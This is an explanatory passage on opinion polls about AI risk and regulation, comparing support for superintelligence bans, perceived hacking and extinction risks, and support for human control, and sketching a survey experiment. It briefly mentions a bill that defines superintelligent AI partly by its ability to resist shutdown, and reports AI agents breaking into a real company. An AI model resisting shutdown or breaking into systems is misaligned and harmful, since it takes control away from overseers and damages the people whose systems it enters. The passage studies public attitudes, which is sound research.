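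In 2023, 63 percent of voters in a poll already wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* In September 2026, 68 percent of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI, Common Dreams reported. We can't tell whether the ban or the pause attracted them. The bill also defined superintelligent AI partly by its ability to resist being shut down, so some of the danger is part of the definition.

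Narrow dangers seem easier to believe in than extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll in which 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults in its September survey worried that AI would harm people on its own, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others.

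These answers look encouraging for arguments that assume only a few dangerous capabilities, but the polls don't measure how many people think such capabilities could lead to an existential catastrophe. Hacking is much milder than extinction, and AI agents had already broken into a real company that summer.

People can also want AI under human control without believing in superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to ensure such control. An author who wants more oversight may therefore not have to persuade the public about superintelligence first. It is harder to win support for stopping AI development altogether, since very few people in the CBS survey wanted that.

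None of these polls randomly assigned people different capability premises, and a search found no published experiment that did so while keeping everything else the same. Such an experiment could describe the same goals, failures of control and final outcome to everyone, and vary only whether the AI was superintelligent, expert-level and very numerous, or good at a few dangerous tasks. It would need about 760 people for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 57 and 64 percent.
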